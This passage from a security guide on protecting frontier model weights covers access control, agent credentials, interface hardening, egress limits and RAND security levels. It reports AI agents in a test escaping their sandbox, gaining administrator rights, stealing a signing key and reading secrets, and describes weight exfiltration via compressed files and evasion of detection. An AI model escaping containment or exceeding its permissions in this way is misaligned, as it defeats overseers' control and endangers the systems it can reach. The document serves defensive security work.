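| Fine-tuning researchers | 46 | 11 | 0 | The training service loads the weights for them |
| Researchers who study the model's internals | 58 | 7 | 0 | The research interface returns activations |
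| People who changed teams | 21 | 1 | 0 | Their new work does not involve weights |
| People who left the company | 5 | 0 | 0 | The company should have closed these accounts on their last day |
| No recorded reason | 10 | 0 | 0 | Nobody could name a task that needs it |
| Total | 180 | 33 | 8 | |

The most urgent finding is the single read by someone who had already changed teams, which the security team has to investigate.

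The eight remaining engineers keep only the right to request access. If they need 40 four-hour sessions in the next six months, they will have raw access for 160 hours in total. Under the old arrangement, 180 accounts had raw access around the clock, or 788,400 account-hours over six months (180 × 4,380). Forty requests in 26 weeks is also few enough for the approvers to read each one properly.

Another 400 researchers can run their own code beside the weights. The company moves 360 of them to a job service that runs their code but lets it write only to registered storage, which the researchers cannot read directly. The other 40 keep non-hardened access because they have to change code on live training runs when something breaks. The total under objective 4 falls from 580 accounts to 48.

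Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of coming under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one account in a year is 44 percent with 580 accounts and 4.7 percent with 48. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a company that expects a state to recruit its staff should assume a higher one. The Code does not set the number of accounts, so the Signatory has to explain why its own number is appropriate for the attackers in its Security Goal.

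The company should also count staff other than researchers who could give themselves access to the weights. If 12 administrators can each edit the access policy, any of them could grant themselves a raw read, which raises the total from 48 to 60. The total returns to 48 once every policy change requires two people from different teams. Appendix 4.4 of the Code covers this indirect route, since its background checks also apply to staff with access to the systems that manage access to the weights.

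The measure allows at most six months between access reviews. A researcher who changes jobs the day after a review could keep their old access for almost half a year, so a change in the staff records should trigger its removal the same day. Reviewers can then find any access that this process failed to remove.

### How software can prove its identity

The listed measure applies multi-factor authentication to software as well as people, but a program that loads the weights can't provide a fingerprint or touch a hardware key. If engineers stored a password and a second secret on the program's machine, an intruder there would copy both at once.

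The wording suggests that the authentication requirement covers software as well as people, because the authentication enforces the authorisation of "software and persons" together. A Signatory could argue that the drafters meant only people, but it is safer to give software an equivalent check that requires several proofs an attacker can't steal together.

When machine 212 in the example starts the loading program, it can provide three such proofs. Attestation identifies the machine and the software it started. A digital signature shows that the program came from the company's build system, which signs only code that two engineers have approved. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, confirms that machine 212 should be serving the finished model. An identity service checks all three proofs and issues a workload identity, which is a certificate that names the program, machine and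 job. The certificate expires after perhaps an hour, and it is useless on another computer because the matching private key stays inside the machine's TPM.

This removes permanent passwords from configuration files, but it makes the identity service a valuable target, because anyone who steals its signing key can issue a certificate to any program.

A cautious Signatory would treat the arrangement as a replacement for the listed measure and justify it in its Model Report. It would have to show that someone who steals one proof does not also get the others, that no program keeps an old password as a fallback, and that the review held every six months also covers software. Staff can test the arrangement by copying machine 212's certificate to another machine, running an unsigned program on machine 212, and requesting a version that the scheduler did not assign to it. The key service should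 refuse all three requests.

### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, often for hours without supervision. It can have a workload identity like any other software, but that identity is weaker evidence of what the agent will do. Engineers who approve a loading program can read its code and know roughly how it will behave, but an agent chooses each step as it goes, partly based on text it has just read. That text may come from an attacker or another agent.

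Objective 4's listed measure limits the number of "people" with access, so a company could read it as not covering AI agents. If each of the eight engineers let 20 agents work in a session with raw access, 160 agents could copy the weights, but the official count would still be eight. That reading defeats the objective, because the Code counts AI models among insider threats. Objective 1 also applies directly, because agents are software and few of them need the weights for their work.

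Each run of an agent should have its own identity that expires when the run ends, and a named employee should be responsible for the agent. The agent should not work inside an employee's session, because the employee's multi-factor login verifies only who was present at the start. The agent may draft a request for raw access, but it should never be able to approve one, create an account or edit an access policy.

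### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents ran on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off for the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also covers what agents did inside OpenAI's own network.

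Many research workloads there used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. On 26 June, agents with this ordinary credential exploited an unknown flaw in the service to gain administrator rights, then created administrator accounts for themselves. Responders discovered the accounts on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. The agents found other flaws within days, and on 13 July they stole the key that the service used to sign its credentials.

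On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found that key among files left over from the earlier activity and made themselves administrators again. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool.

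OpenAI did not state whether the agents reached any model weights. Its technical report does not describe agents reading or copying a model file, but OpenAI named only a few of the 956 secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the secrets gave access to model storage. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour. However, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the period they reviewed ended before the agents read the secrets.

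OpenAI restricted access to the weights afterwards. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had encrypted the research model, closed it to research access and moved the checkpoints to restricted storage. It had also removed available copies from their original research locations and begun changing the keys. These steps suggest that the weights had been easier to reach than OpenAI now considers safe, but they are not evidence of theft, because a company might take them after any serious breach. On 29 July, six days after the first lock-down, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had since identified. An up-to-date registry should make finding related checkpoints much faster.

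In August, OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models but did not explain who may still read the raw files. OpenAI had also paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools, then reviewed workloads case by case to decide which could resume.

Better access lists alone would not have stopped agents that could find unknown flaws. A separate credential for each run would have let responders trace and cut off one run without disturbing the others, though it might not have prevented the escalation to administrator rights. Tighter permissions could also have left fewer secrets within reach of a single compromised machine.

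The timing of the incident is a problem for any control that works on a six-month cycle. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs, including suspicious activity that on-call staff investigated on 27 June before advising that the test could continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

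### Failures a reviewer should look for

Permanent access is the easiest failure to find, because a reviewer can ask for a list of every credential that opens weight storage, sorted by expiry date. During the OpenAI incident, agents obtained access tokens valid for a year, which would outlast a six-monthly review. If someone has also stolen the key that signs such tokens, revoking them is not enough, so the company has to be able to replace that key quickly.

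When people share a service account, the log records the account but not who used it. If 60 engineers know the password for "training-service", the security team can't tell which of them read a checkpoint, and it can't remove one engineer's access without changing the password for everyone. The Code's general measures in Appendix 4.1 include restrictions on account sharing. A reviewer can check for sharing by picking 20 raw reads from the log and asking staff to name the person or program behind each one.

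Administrators often have indirect routes to the weights even when policy denies them direct access. An administrator who can reset an approver's password can approve their own request, and one who can add members to groups can join the group with raw access. The best check is to have an administrator try each route on a dummy model while the security team watches for the alert.

An access review can take place on schedule and achieve nothing. A manager given 180 names and an "approve all" button may finish in six minutes, or two seconds per name. The form should show when each account last used its access, and accounts that the manager does not actively confirm should lose access. The security team can also slip ten test accounts with no valid reason for access into the list. If the manager approves them, someone else has to redo the review.

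## Hardening interfaces and limiting what can leave

People with permission to use a model reach it through software, and the design of that software determines how much of the model they can take away. Under objective 2 of Appendix 4.3 in the *Code of Practice*, a Signatory reviews every software interface with access to the weights for vulnerabilities and data leaks. Under objective 3, it hardens those interfaces against exfiltration, "using methods such as output rate limiting".

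### What a hardened interface permits and refuses

A developer usually runs at least four kinds of interface. The serving API answers customers. A fine-tuning service trains the model further on data that a customer or researcher supplies. Evaluation tools send it thousands of test prompts, often to a version with few safeguards. Interpretability tools let researchers study the model's activations. The Code doesn't describe a hardened version of any of them, but a reasonable design would look like this:

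| Interface | Permits | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Serving API | Prompts and answers, up to a limit per account | Probability scores for the whole vocabulary; debugging functions; customers' own code on the machines that hold the weights |
| Fine-tuning service | Uploading data, choosing from fixed settings, using the result through the API | Downloading the trained model; custom training code |
| Evaluation tools | Large batches of prompts, versions with fewer safeguards, scores for selected answers | Reading model files; internet access from the test environment |
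| Interpretability tools | Calculations that run beside the model; export of charts, averages and small samples | Functions that return weights; bulk export of activations |

Interpretability tools are the hardest to limit, because legitimate research produces so much data. Suppose the example model has 120 layers, and each layer passes on 25,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token:

120 × 25,000 × 2 bytes = 6 MB per token

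A single prompt of 1,000 tokens then produces 6 GB of activations, and 333 such prompts produce as much data as the 2 TB weight file. A limit loose enough for researchers to download this much data would also let the weights through. It is safer to run the analysis beside the model and export only the results, since a chart rarely takes up more than 1 MB. Activations can also reveal weights indirectly, because a layer's matching inputs and outputs contain information about its weights.

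The Code complicates limits on what can leave, because the access that Appendix 3.4 requires for evaluation teams can also include gradients and logits. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the result, and logits are the raw scores from which the model picks its next token. A full set of gradients has one number per weight, so at 16 bits each it is as large as the weight file. Under the same appendix, Signatories are to consider the security risks of such access and protect the evaluations accordingly.

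Under Appendix 3.5, a Signatory may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A limiter that counts bytes and discards the content seems compatible with this rule. A scanner that searches outputs for hidden data would need permission, so the Signatory should obtain it before testing starts.

### What human and automated reviews look for

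A human reviewer starts with the machine that holds the decrypted weights and traces every route by which data could leave it. Error messages, log files and performance reports are easier to overlook than the model's ordinary answers. For example, if a research tool attaches a section of memory to each crash report, that section may contain weights, and a user who can trigger the crash repeatedly can collect more each time. Reviewers also have to consider functions in combination, because two that are harmless on their own can leak data together.

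Automated tools are better at checking every change, every day. They look for dangerous functions, missing permission checks, passwords left in the code and libraries with known flaws. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a Claude model that reads proposed code changes and also looks for mismatches between a change's intended and actual behavior. Separate tests check security rules directly, for example by confirming that two machines can't exchange network traffic if the rules forbid it.

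Anthropic staff also review code before it enters shared codebases. According to the company's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections (the third tier of its safety and security standards), the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure have extra controls: some changes need additional reviews, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the most critical parts.

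These reviews have a gap that matters for objective 2. Anthropic says its automated review is mainly relevant to infrastructure code, because researchers merge their own code into the main codebase less consistently. Interpretability tools often begin as research code, so the interfaces with the deepest access to a model may get the least review. A company can close this gap by running only code from reviewed repositories on machines that hold weights.

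The Code joins the two kinds of review with "and/or", so a Signatory can rely on automated review alone. That review must then be at least as strict as the strictest automated review the company uses for other sensitive code. Suppose the code for the company's login system goes through three scanners, and any serious finding blocks its release. If the research interface goes through only one scanner, whose warnings engineers can dismiss, the company does not meet the benchmark.

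This benchmark is relative, so a company that reviews all its code poorly could easily meet it, though it would still have to achieve the objective and its own Security Goal. The automated option also covers only "interface code", which leaves out many settings that determine what the code can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. A scan of Anthropic's own interface code could easily have missed that error, so it is sensible to do both reviews and include the configuration.

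### Limiting a user and limiting a building

An output rate limit restricts how much one account can receive from an interface, while an egress limit restricts how much data can leave a network or facility, whichever account or program sends it. The Code names only the output rate limit, and only as an example.

For text, a per-user limit can be very effective against a single account. A tester limited to 100,000 tokens an hour, at about 5 bytes each, can receive about 0.5 MB an hour. Running continuously, the account would need more than 450 years to receive 2 TB. But 10,000 accounts with the same limit could receive it in about 17 days, so the company also has to add up the output across accounts.

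An intruder with administrator rights on a serving machine can bypass the interface and its output limit by sending the file directly. An egress limit still applies if the company enforces it on separate network equipment. Engineers send all outgoing traffic through a few gateways, each of which counts the bytes, slows or blocks anything over the limit, and raises an alert. Nobody should be able to change the limit from the machines it restricts.

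An egress limit does almost nothing to stop someone from copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers. Ten thousand long transcripts of 100 KB each total only 1 GB, a two-thousandth of the weight file's size. A developer therefore needs both limits, although objective 3, as worded, covers only the exfiltration of weights.

A Signatory that adds an egress limit to hardened interfaces can describe the limit in the Model Report as a further mitigation. Replacing hardening with such a limit would be harder to justify, because the limit acts after someone has reached the weights.

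### How long 2 TB takes to leave

The file contains 16 trillion bits, so the minimum transfer time is:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ bits per second = seconds

| Egress limit | 16-bit version, 2 TB | 4-bit version, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance. In practice they share it with legitimate traffic, which either slows them down or pushes total traffic over the limit. But a thief can go faster by copying from several facilities that hold the model at once. If three sites each allow 1 Mbit/s, someone who has broken into all of them needs 62 days instead of 185.

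A company can set the limit as a daily total instead of a constant speed. At 1 Mbit/s, 10.8 GB can leave in a day. With a daily budget of 10.8 GB, a researcher can send a 1 GB file in seconds, and the daily maximum stays the same. The alert system then has to detect budgets that run out every day.

The limit only buys time, and the time is worth something only if the company is likely to notice the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model with a fixed chance *p* of detecting the attacker each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is then:

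(1 − *p*)^*T*

The paper assumes a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, because a careful attacker would try to avoid notice. At that rate, a thief who needs 185 days escapes detection 83 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance per day, the figure falls to 16 percent. The paper acknowledges that its formula ignores how sending more data makes detection more likely, but the results show why a company should test its monitoring before it relies on a low limit on outgoing data.

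### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, gives the clearest published account of such a limit. It describes egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold Anthropic's weights. Because the weights are large files, this restriction makes them harder to steal. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic described the controls as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new measures.

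In the longer term, the company expects to reach limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after significantly compromising its systems in other ways. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that egress controls are a step towards this.

To restrict outgoing traffic, Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Another company would probably learn as much, since it can't set a sensible limit without knowing which backups, monitoring services and research tools send data out.

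By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the controls preliminary, but it claimed only that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". None of these descriptions gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. A security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), confirms that egress limits were still among the ten controls Anthropic listed that month. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so the egress limits may be among them.

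### Why research systems are easier to cap than public ones

Suppose the 1,000 researchers in the running example work inside the secure environment and each take out 10 MB of charts, tables and code a day. Together they need 10 GB a day, which fits within a limit of 1 Mbit/s. Sending out the 2 TB file at 10 GB a day would take 200 days.

A public service has to send out far more. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits:

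100,000,000 × 240,000 bits = 24 trillion bits = 3 TB a day

This volume is assumed, not measured, but even a tenth of it would be 300 GB a day. By the paper's figures, the service sends out one and a half times the size of the weight file every day as ordinary text. A cap set at the service's average rate of 278 Mbit/s would still let 2 TB through in 16 hours, and the actual cap would have to be higher because traffic in busy hours is well above average.

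Adding one compressed image per user per day raises the total from 3 TB to 153 TB. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that run the language model from the systems that assemble images, voice and text for the user. The company can then set a tight cap on data leaving the language model servers, which need to send out only text, and a looser cap on the other systems.

Splitting traffic among serving machines in several regions allows a lower cap at each site. This helps against an intruder at one site but not against one who can extract data from all of them. For a cap to protect the weights at a large public service, the company has to reduce legitimate traffic and assume that a thief will compress the weights.

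### Smaller weights lower the safe limit

A thief can accept a smaller file than the quantised versions that companies run, even if the model is unusable at first, as long as further training restores it. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

The paper's best result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair training, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5 percent for the original. Randomly generated weights given the same training scored only 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the compressed file had preserved the original model's knowledge. The paper describes the reduction as 16-fold, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 gives about 14.

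The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per parameter and to 61.2 percent at about 2.3. An existing compression method did as well at 3 bits. Qwen2-7B received 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, which may explain part of its loss. For Llama-3-70B, the paper reports that the weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, but the team did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

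Nobody has published such a test on a trillion-parameter model, so a developer has to choose which result to plan for. Suppose the company in the example wants any theft to take at least 90 days:

| Version the thief could use | Size | Highest egress limit for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 2.1 Mbit/s |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 0.51 Mbit/s |
| 1.15 bits, as for Qwen2-1.5B | 0.14 TB | 0.15 Mbit/s |
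| 0.1 bits, as for Llama-3-70B, usefulness untested | 0.0125 TB | 0.013 Mbit/s |

A company should plan for at least the 4-bit row, because engineers already use 4-bit versions. The 1.15-bit row is a cautious choice that a research environment might still manage, since it allows 1.6 GB a day. The last row would leave the 1,000 researchers about 0.14 MB each and isn't worth adopting on the present evidence. If the limit stays at 1 Mbit/s and the thief uses the 1.15-bit version, the theft takes 13 days. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, the thief has an 87 percent chance of escaping notice, instead of 16 percent.

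Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Transforming the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, failed because an attacker could largely reverse the change. A hidden watermark that recorded when and where a copy was made worked better. The team could still read it without errors after moderate fine-tuning, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

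A watermark could help an investigator identify which of hundreds of copies of the weights a thief took, though it doesn't prevent the theft. Ordinary hashes can't identify the stolen copy. Each watermarked copy would have a different hash, which the registry would have to record.

### Smaller answers make a lower limit possible

The other half of the problem is the 3 TB of legitimate text. A service could compress each answer inside the secure environment and restore it outside the cap, so users still receive the full text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

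The first method preserves every word. A language model predicts the text, and the encoder stores only the information needed to correct the predictions. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, a standard model compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size. Versions tuned to particular topics reached 9 percent, or 10 percent when software had to choose the topic from the prompt alone.

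The second method first has the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to between 3.4 and 3.9 percent of their original size.

In the third, a small model outside the limit drafts an answer and asks a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only ten bits have to cross the limit, which is 0.06 to 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer. The tests mainly used Anthropic's small Claude Haiku and large Claude Opus models.

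Applied to the assumed 3 TB a day, these results would change the time needed to send out the weights as follows. The cap in each row equals the legitimate traffic.

| Outgoing text | Volume a day | 2 TB version | 4-bit version | 1.15-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3 TB | 16 hours | 4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Compressed without loss, 10 percent | 0.3 TB | 6.7 days | 1.7 days | 12 hours |
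| Rewritten briefly, 3.9 percent | 0.12 TB | 17 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, 0.4 percent | 0.012 TB | 167 days | 42 days | 12 days |

The table is a rough guide, because the paper measured size against a simple coding of tokens and tested the last two methods on problems with checkable answers. Results may differ for conversations, translations and long documents. With lossless compression alone, public serving is still far from meeting a 90-day limit.

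The yes-or-no method comes closest, but its results are the least convincing for everyday use. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved, the method recovered 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier benchmarks came from making Haiku check its work. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19 percent when it answered its own questions and 23 percent when Opus answered them. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't have in a real service. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little.

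All three methods require extra computation. Exact compression also requires sender and receiver to calculate identical predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can make an answer undecodable. The two lossy methods give users a reconstruction of the answer, and users may not be told this. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the resulting errors could matter most in high-stakes work, and that choosing compact wording may remove useful explanations. They propose stricter limits for more capable models, which would at least confine these drawbacks to the models most worth stealing.

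### What people have extracted through public APIs

An API can reveal information about a model's weights without a security breach. Brown and colleagues report that in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's exact final layer using only its API. The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so detailed scores reveal information about that layer.

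The result matters mainly as a warning, because the attack recovers only a small part of a model. If the example model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and uses 25,000 numbers for each, its final layer contains 2.5 billion parameters, or 0.25 percent of the total. That layer isn't enough to run the model, but it reveals the width of the network. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder. A hardened API returns scores for only a few likely tokens, or none, and doesn't let customers adjust the scores and then read the exact results.

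Developers now worry more about distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model contains none of the original weights, and Brown and colleagues note that it usually performs significantly worse. But it can still acquire dangerous abilities from the original, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

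Anthropic has responded by showing users less of its models' reasoning. According to rud.is, it has summarised its models' extended thinking by default since Claude Opus 4. For Claude Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text between tool calls. Anthropic tested the defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and cyber tasks, while results in biology were mixed. The company called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

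Such restrictions may also push attackers towards the weights, because each legitimate route a developer closes makes stealing the file comparatively more attractive, according to rud.is's summary of the August report. Tightening the public API is therefore a reason to check the egress limit as well.

### What the limits cost researchers

Downloading the 6 GB of activations from a single prompt takes 80 minutes at 10 Mbit/s, even with no other traffic on the connection. An outside evaluator would wait 56 days for activations from 1,000 such prompts. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a Signatory that forced evaluators to download the data would struggle to give them adequate access. The Signatory therefore has to provide computers and analysis software inside the secure environment.

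These controls mean that researchers can't quickly try a new program on their own laptops, and that each new tool needs a review before it runs beside the weights. Outside teams may also hesitate to run confidential tests on the developer's machines. The developer can reduce these problems with a library of approved operations, a fast review process and small export allowances that need no approval.

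The company needs to move the weights themselves less often, but at 10 Mbit/s a new model would take 18.5 days to get from the training site to a serving site, so the company needs an approved fast route or encrypted drives. A fast route is an exception to the limit, and an intruder will look for it. It should open only for a scheduled transfer, accept only the registered encrypted file, connect only to the named destination and close when the transfer ends. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its remaining tasks, which suggests that such exceptions are hard to avoid.

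### Signs that a limit is not working

An outbound data limit that nobody ever reaches is probably too high. A limit of 2 TB a day, for example, barely constrains a research environment that normally sends 10 GB. If the limit is too low, the list of exceptions grows. When most traffic leaves through exempt routes, the limit protects very little, and the company has to include those routes when it calculates how fast the weights could leave.

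At a public service, the best check is to compare the serving software's count of tokens produced with the gateway's independent count of bytes sent out. The ratio should stay fairly stable for each type of traffic. A 5 percent rise in outgoing data with no matching rise in tokens would mean an extra 150 GB a day, enough to carry away the 1.15-bit version in about a day. Data hidden inside normal-looking answers wouldn't change the ratio, so the company also needs to look for answers that differ from what the model should have produced.

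Groups of accounts that stay just below the output limit around the clock are another warning sign, especially if they were all opened in the same week. A busy customer may use a single account this way, but if a thousand accounts start and stop together, they probably belong to the same owner.

A company should also test the limit by trying to exceed it. With a daily budget of 10.8 GB, staff can try to send a 20 GB dummy file from the research environment, first in one piece and then split across several accounts, machines and sites. Every attempt should stop at the budget and raise an alert while the transfer is still running. Staff can test environments that should have no connection at all by requesting an outside web page from them. Anthropic now requires organisations that evaluate its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use hardened sandboxes without internet access,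 according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Staff should run the web-page test before each evaluation, because changing one setting can reconnect an offline sandbox.

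## How the measures compare with RAND's security levels and later standards

The ten objectives set out what a Signatory has to protect, but not how strong an attacker the listed measures would stop. Judging that requires an outside scale. The only one the *Code of Practice* names for Model Reports is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and a Signatory doesn't have to reach any particular level on that scale.

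### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists working on national security. RAND used these interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeovers. It included a vector if there was evidence of its use in real attacks, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

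RAND then divided attackers into five classes by resources and capabilities, and the experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed a measure against a particular vector in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, partly to build in overlapping defences.

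| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
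| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely.

The scale becomes less reliable at higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists of measures, which it calls benchmarks, are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

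### The ten objectives beside the benchmarks

For each item in the Code, the table lists the lowest RAND security level that includes a comparable measure. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Item in the Code | Lowest level | What RAND asks for there | How the Code compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(1) Registry of copies | SL3 | A few centrally managed locations and a record of every authorised full copy | Weaker than SL3 on locations, stronger than SL2, which tolerates untracked copies |
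| 4.2(2) Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | SL2 | Weights on servers only, and software that blocks improper copies or regular searches for them | Weaker, because a managed laptop may hold weights |
| 4.2(3) Encryption | SL2 | 256-bit encryption in storage, keys in a key management system, no plaintext on public or unencrypted channels | Stronger, with 256-bit security in transport too and keys in hardware |
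| 4.2(4) Decryption only into non-persistent memory | SL4, by implication | Only audited code inside a TEE decrypts the weights | Stronger than SL1 to SL3, which have no such rule |
| 4.2(5) Confidential computing | SL4 | TEEs "when available", resistant to physical attack and limited to audited, signed code | Similar, with attestation but fewer conditions |
| 4.2(6) Physical access and inspections | SL2 for access, SL3 for inspections | Sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example) and for devices (monthly, for example) | Similar to SL3, but without suggested intervals |
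| 4.3(1) Authorisation and multi-factor login | SL2 | Hardware security keys and frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Weaker, because any second factor will do and six months may pass between checks |
| 4.3(2) Review of interfaces | SL3 | As little code as possible with access to weights, and two people to approve changes | Weaker, because an automated review can be enough |
| 4.3(3) Hardened interfaces | SL3 | One of three approved designs for every interface | Same aim, but no design or figure |
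| 4.3(4) Few people with non-hardened access | SL3 | No ordinary read access for anyone, and caps on the number of people with other kinds of access | Weaker, because the Code gives no number and allows direct reading |

Of the ten measures, three first appear in full at SL2, five at SL3 and two at SL4. The list resembles an incomplete SL3. Its storage rules are mostly those of SL2, its interface rules are a looser version of SL3's, and confidential computing comes from SL4.

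The Code's drafters probably worked from the tables in RAND's report. Appendix 4.1 shares the labels "restrictions on device and account sharing", "strong password enforcement", "strong access management tools" and "802.1x authentication" (a check on devices before they join a network) with the report. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes disgruntled employees and industrial spies, whom RAND places among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

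A developer can follow RAND closely and still depart from the Code. RAND recommends a key management system at SL2, but under the Code this system replaces the TPM and needs a justification. A table of RAND levels would not be enough to justify the substitution, because a key service with a lax access policy would fit RAND's description without preventing unauthorised access.

### What SL3 contains that the Code's list lacks

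Several SL3 measures that bear directly on weights have no counterpart in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3:

- Several people, including a key executive, approve each new full copy.
- Machines that store weights or their keys run no less-secure software and serve no other organisation, which rules out ordinary shared cloud servers.
- Staff regularly compare all security software with a protected clean version, so that they notice tampering.
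- A security specialist reviews sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay.
- Two independent layers protect the weights, and testers count the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system.

The gap in outside testing is more surprising, because the Code's requirements fall below SL2. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation reviews the system and tries to break in before the company may consider it secure. At SL3, an elite outside team also receives the design, the code and employee credentials. Appendix 4.5 of the Code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge whether its expertise is adequate. The appendix also requires frequent red-teaming as appropriate, but the company's own staff can do this.

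The Code goes further than SL3 in other places. Its periodic integrity tests for staff correspond to a measure RAND introduces at SL4. It also treats AI models as possible insiders and requires sandboxes around them, whereas RAND's insider-threat programme covers employees.

### Three ways to harden an interface

RAND's SL3 describes hardening in more detail than Appendix 4.3 does. It offers three designs, and every interface to every copy of the weights must use at least one.

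In one design, users can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. RAND suggests two such functions for fine-tuning. The first takes input vectors and returns the final layer's output, and the second takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Researchers never receive the gradients of the weights. Certification is difficult because a function can leak weights even if it never returns them directly. For example, an engineer could extract weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function (a measure of the model's error) the user chooses and returns the result.

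Another design lets authorised users run any code but limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the 2 TB in the running example, the limit is 20 GB a year. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file's size in memory, because 4-bit copies work well and even part of a model may be dangerous. On that assumption, the limit falls to 2 GB a year.

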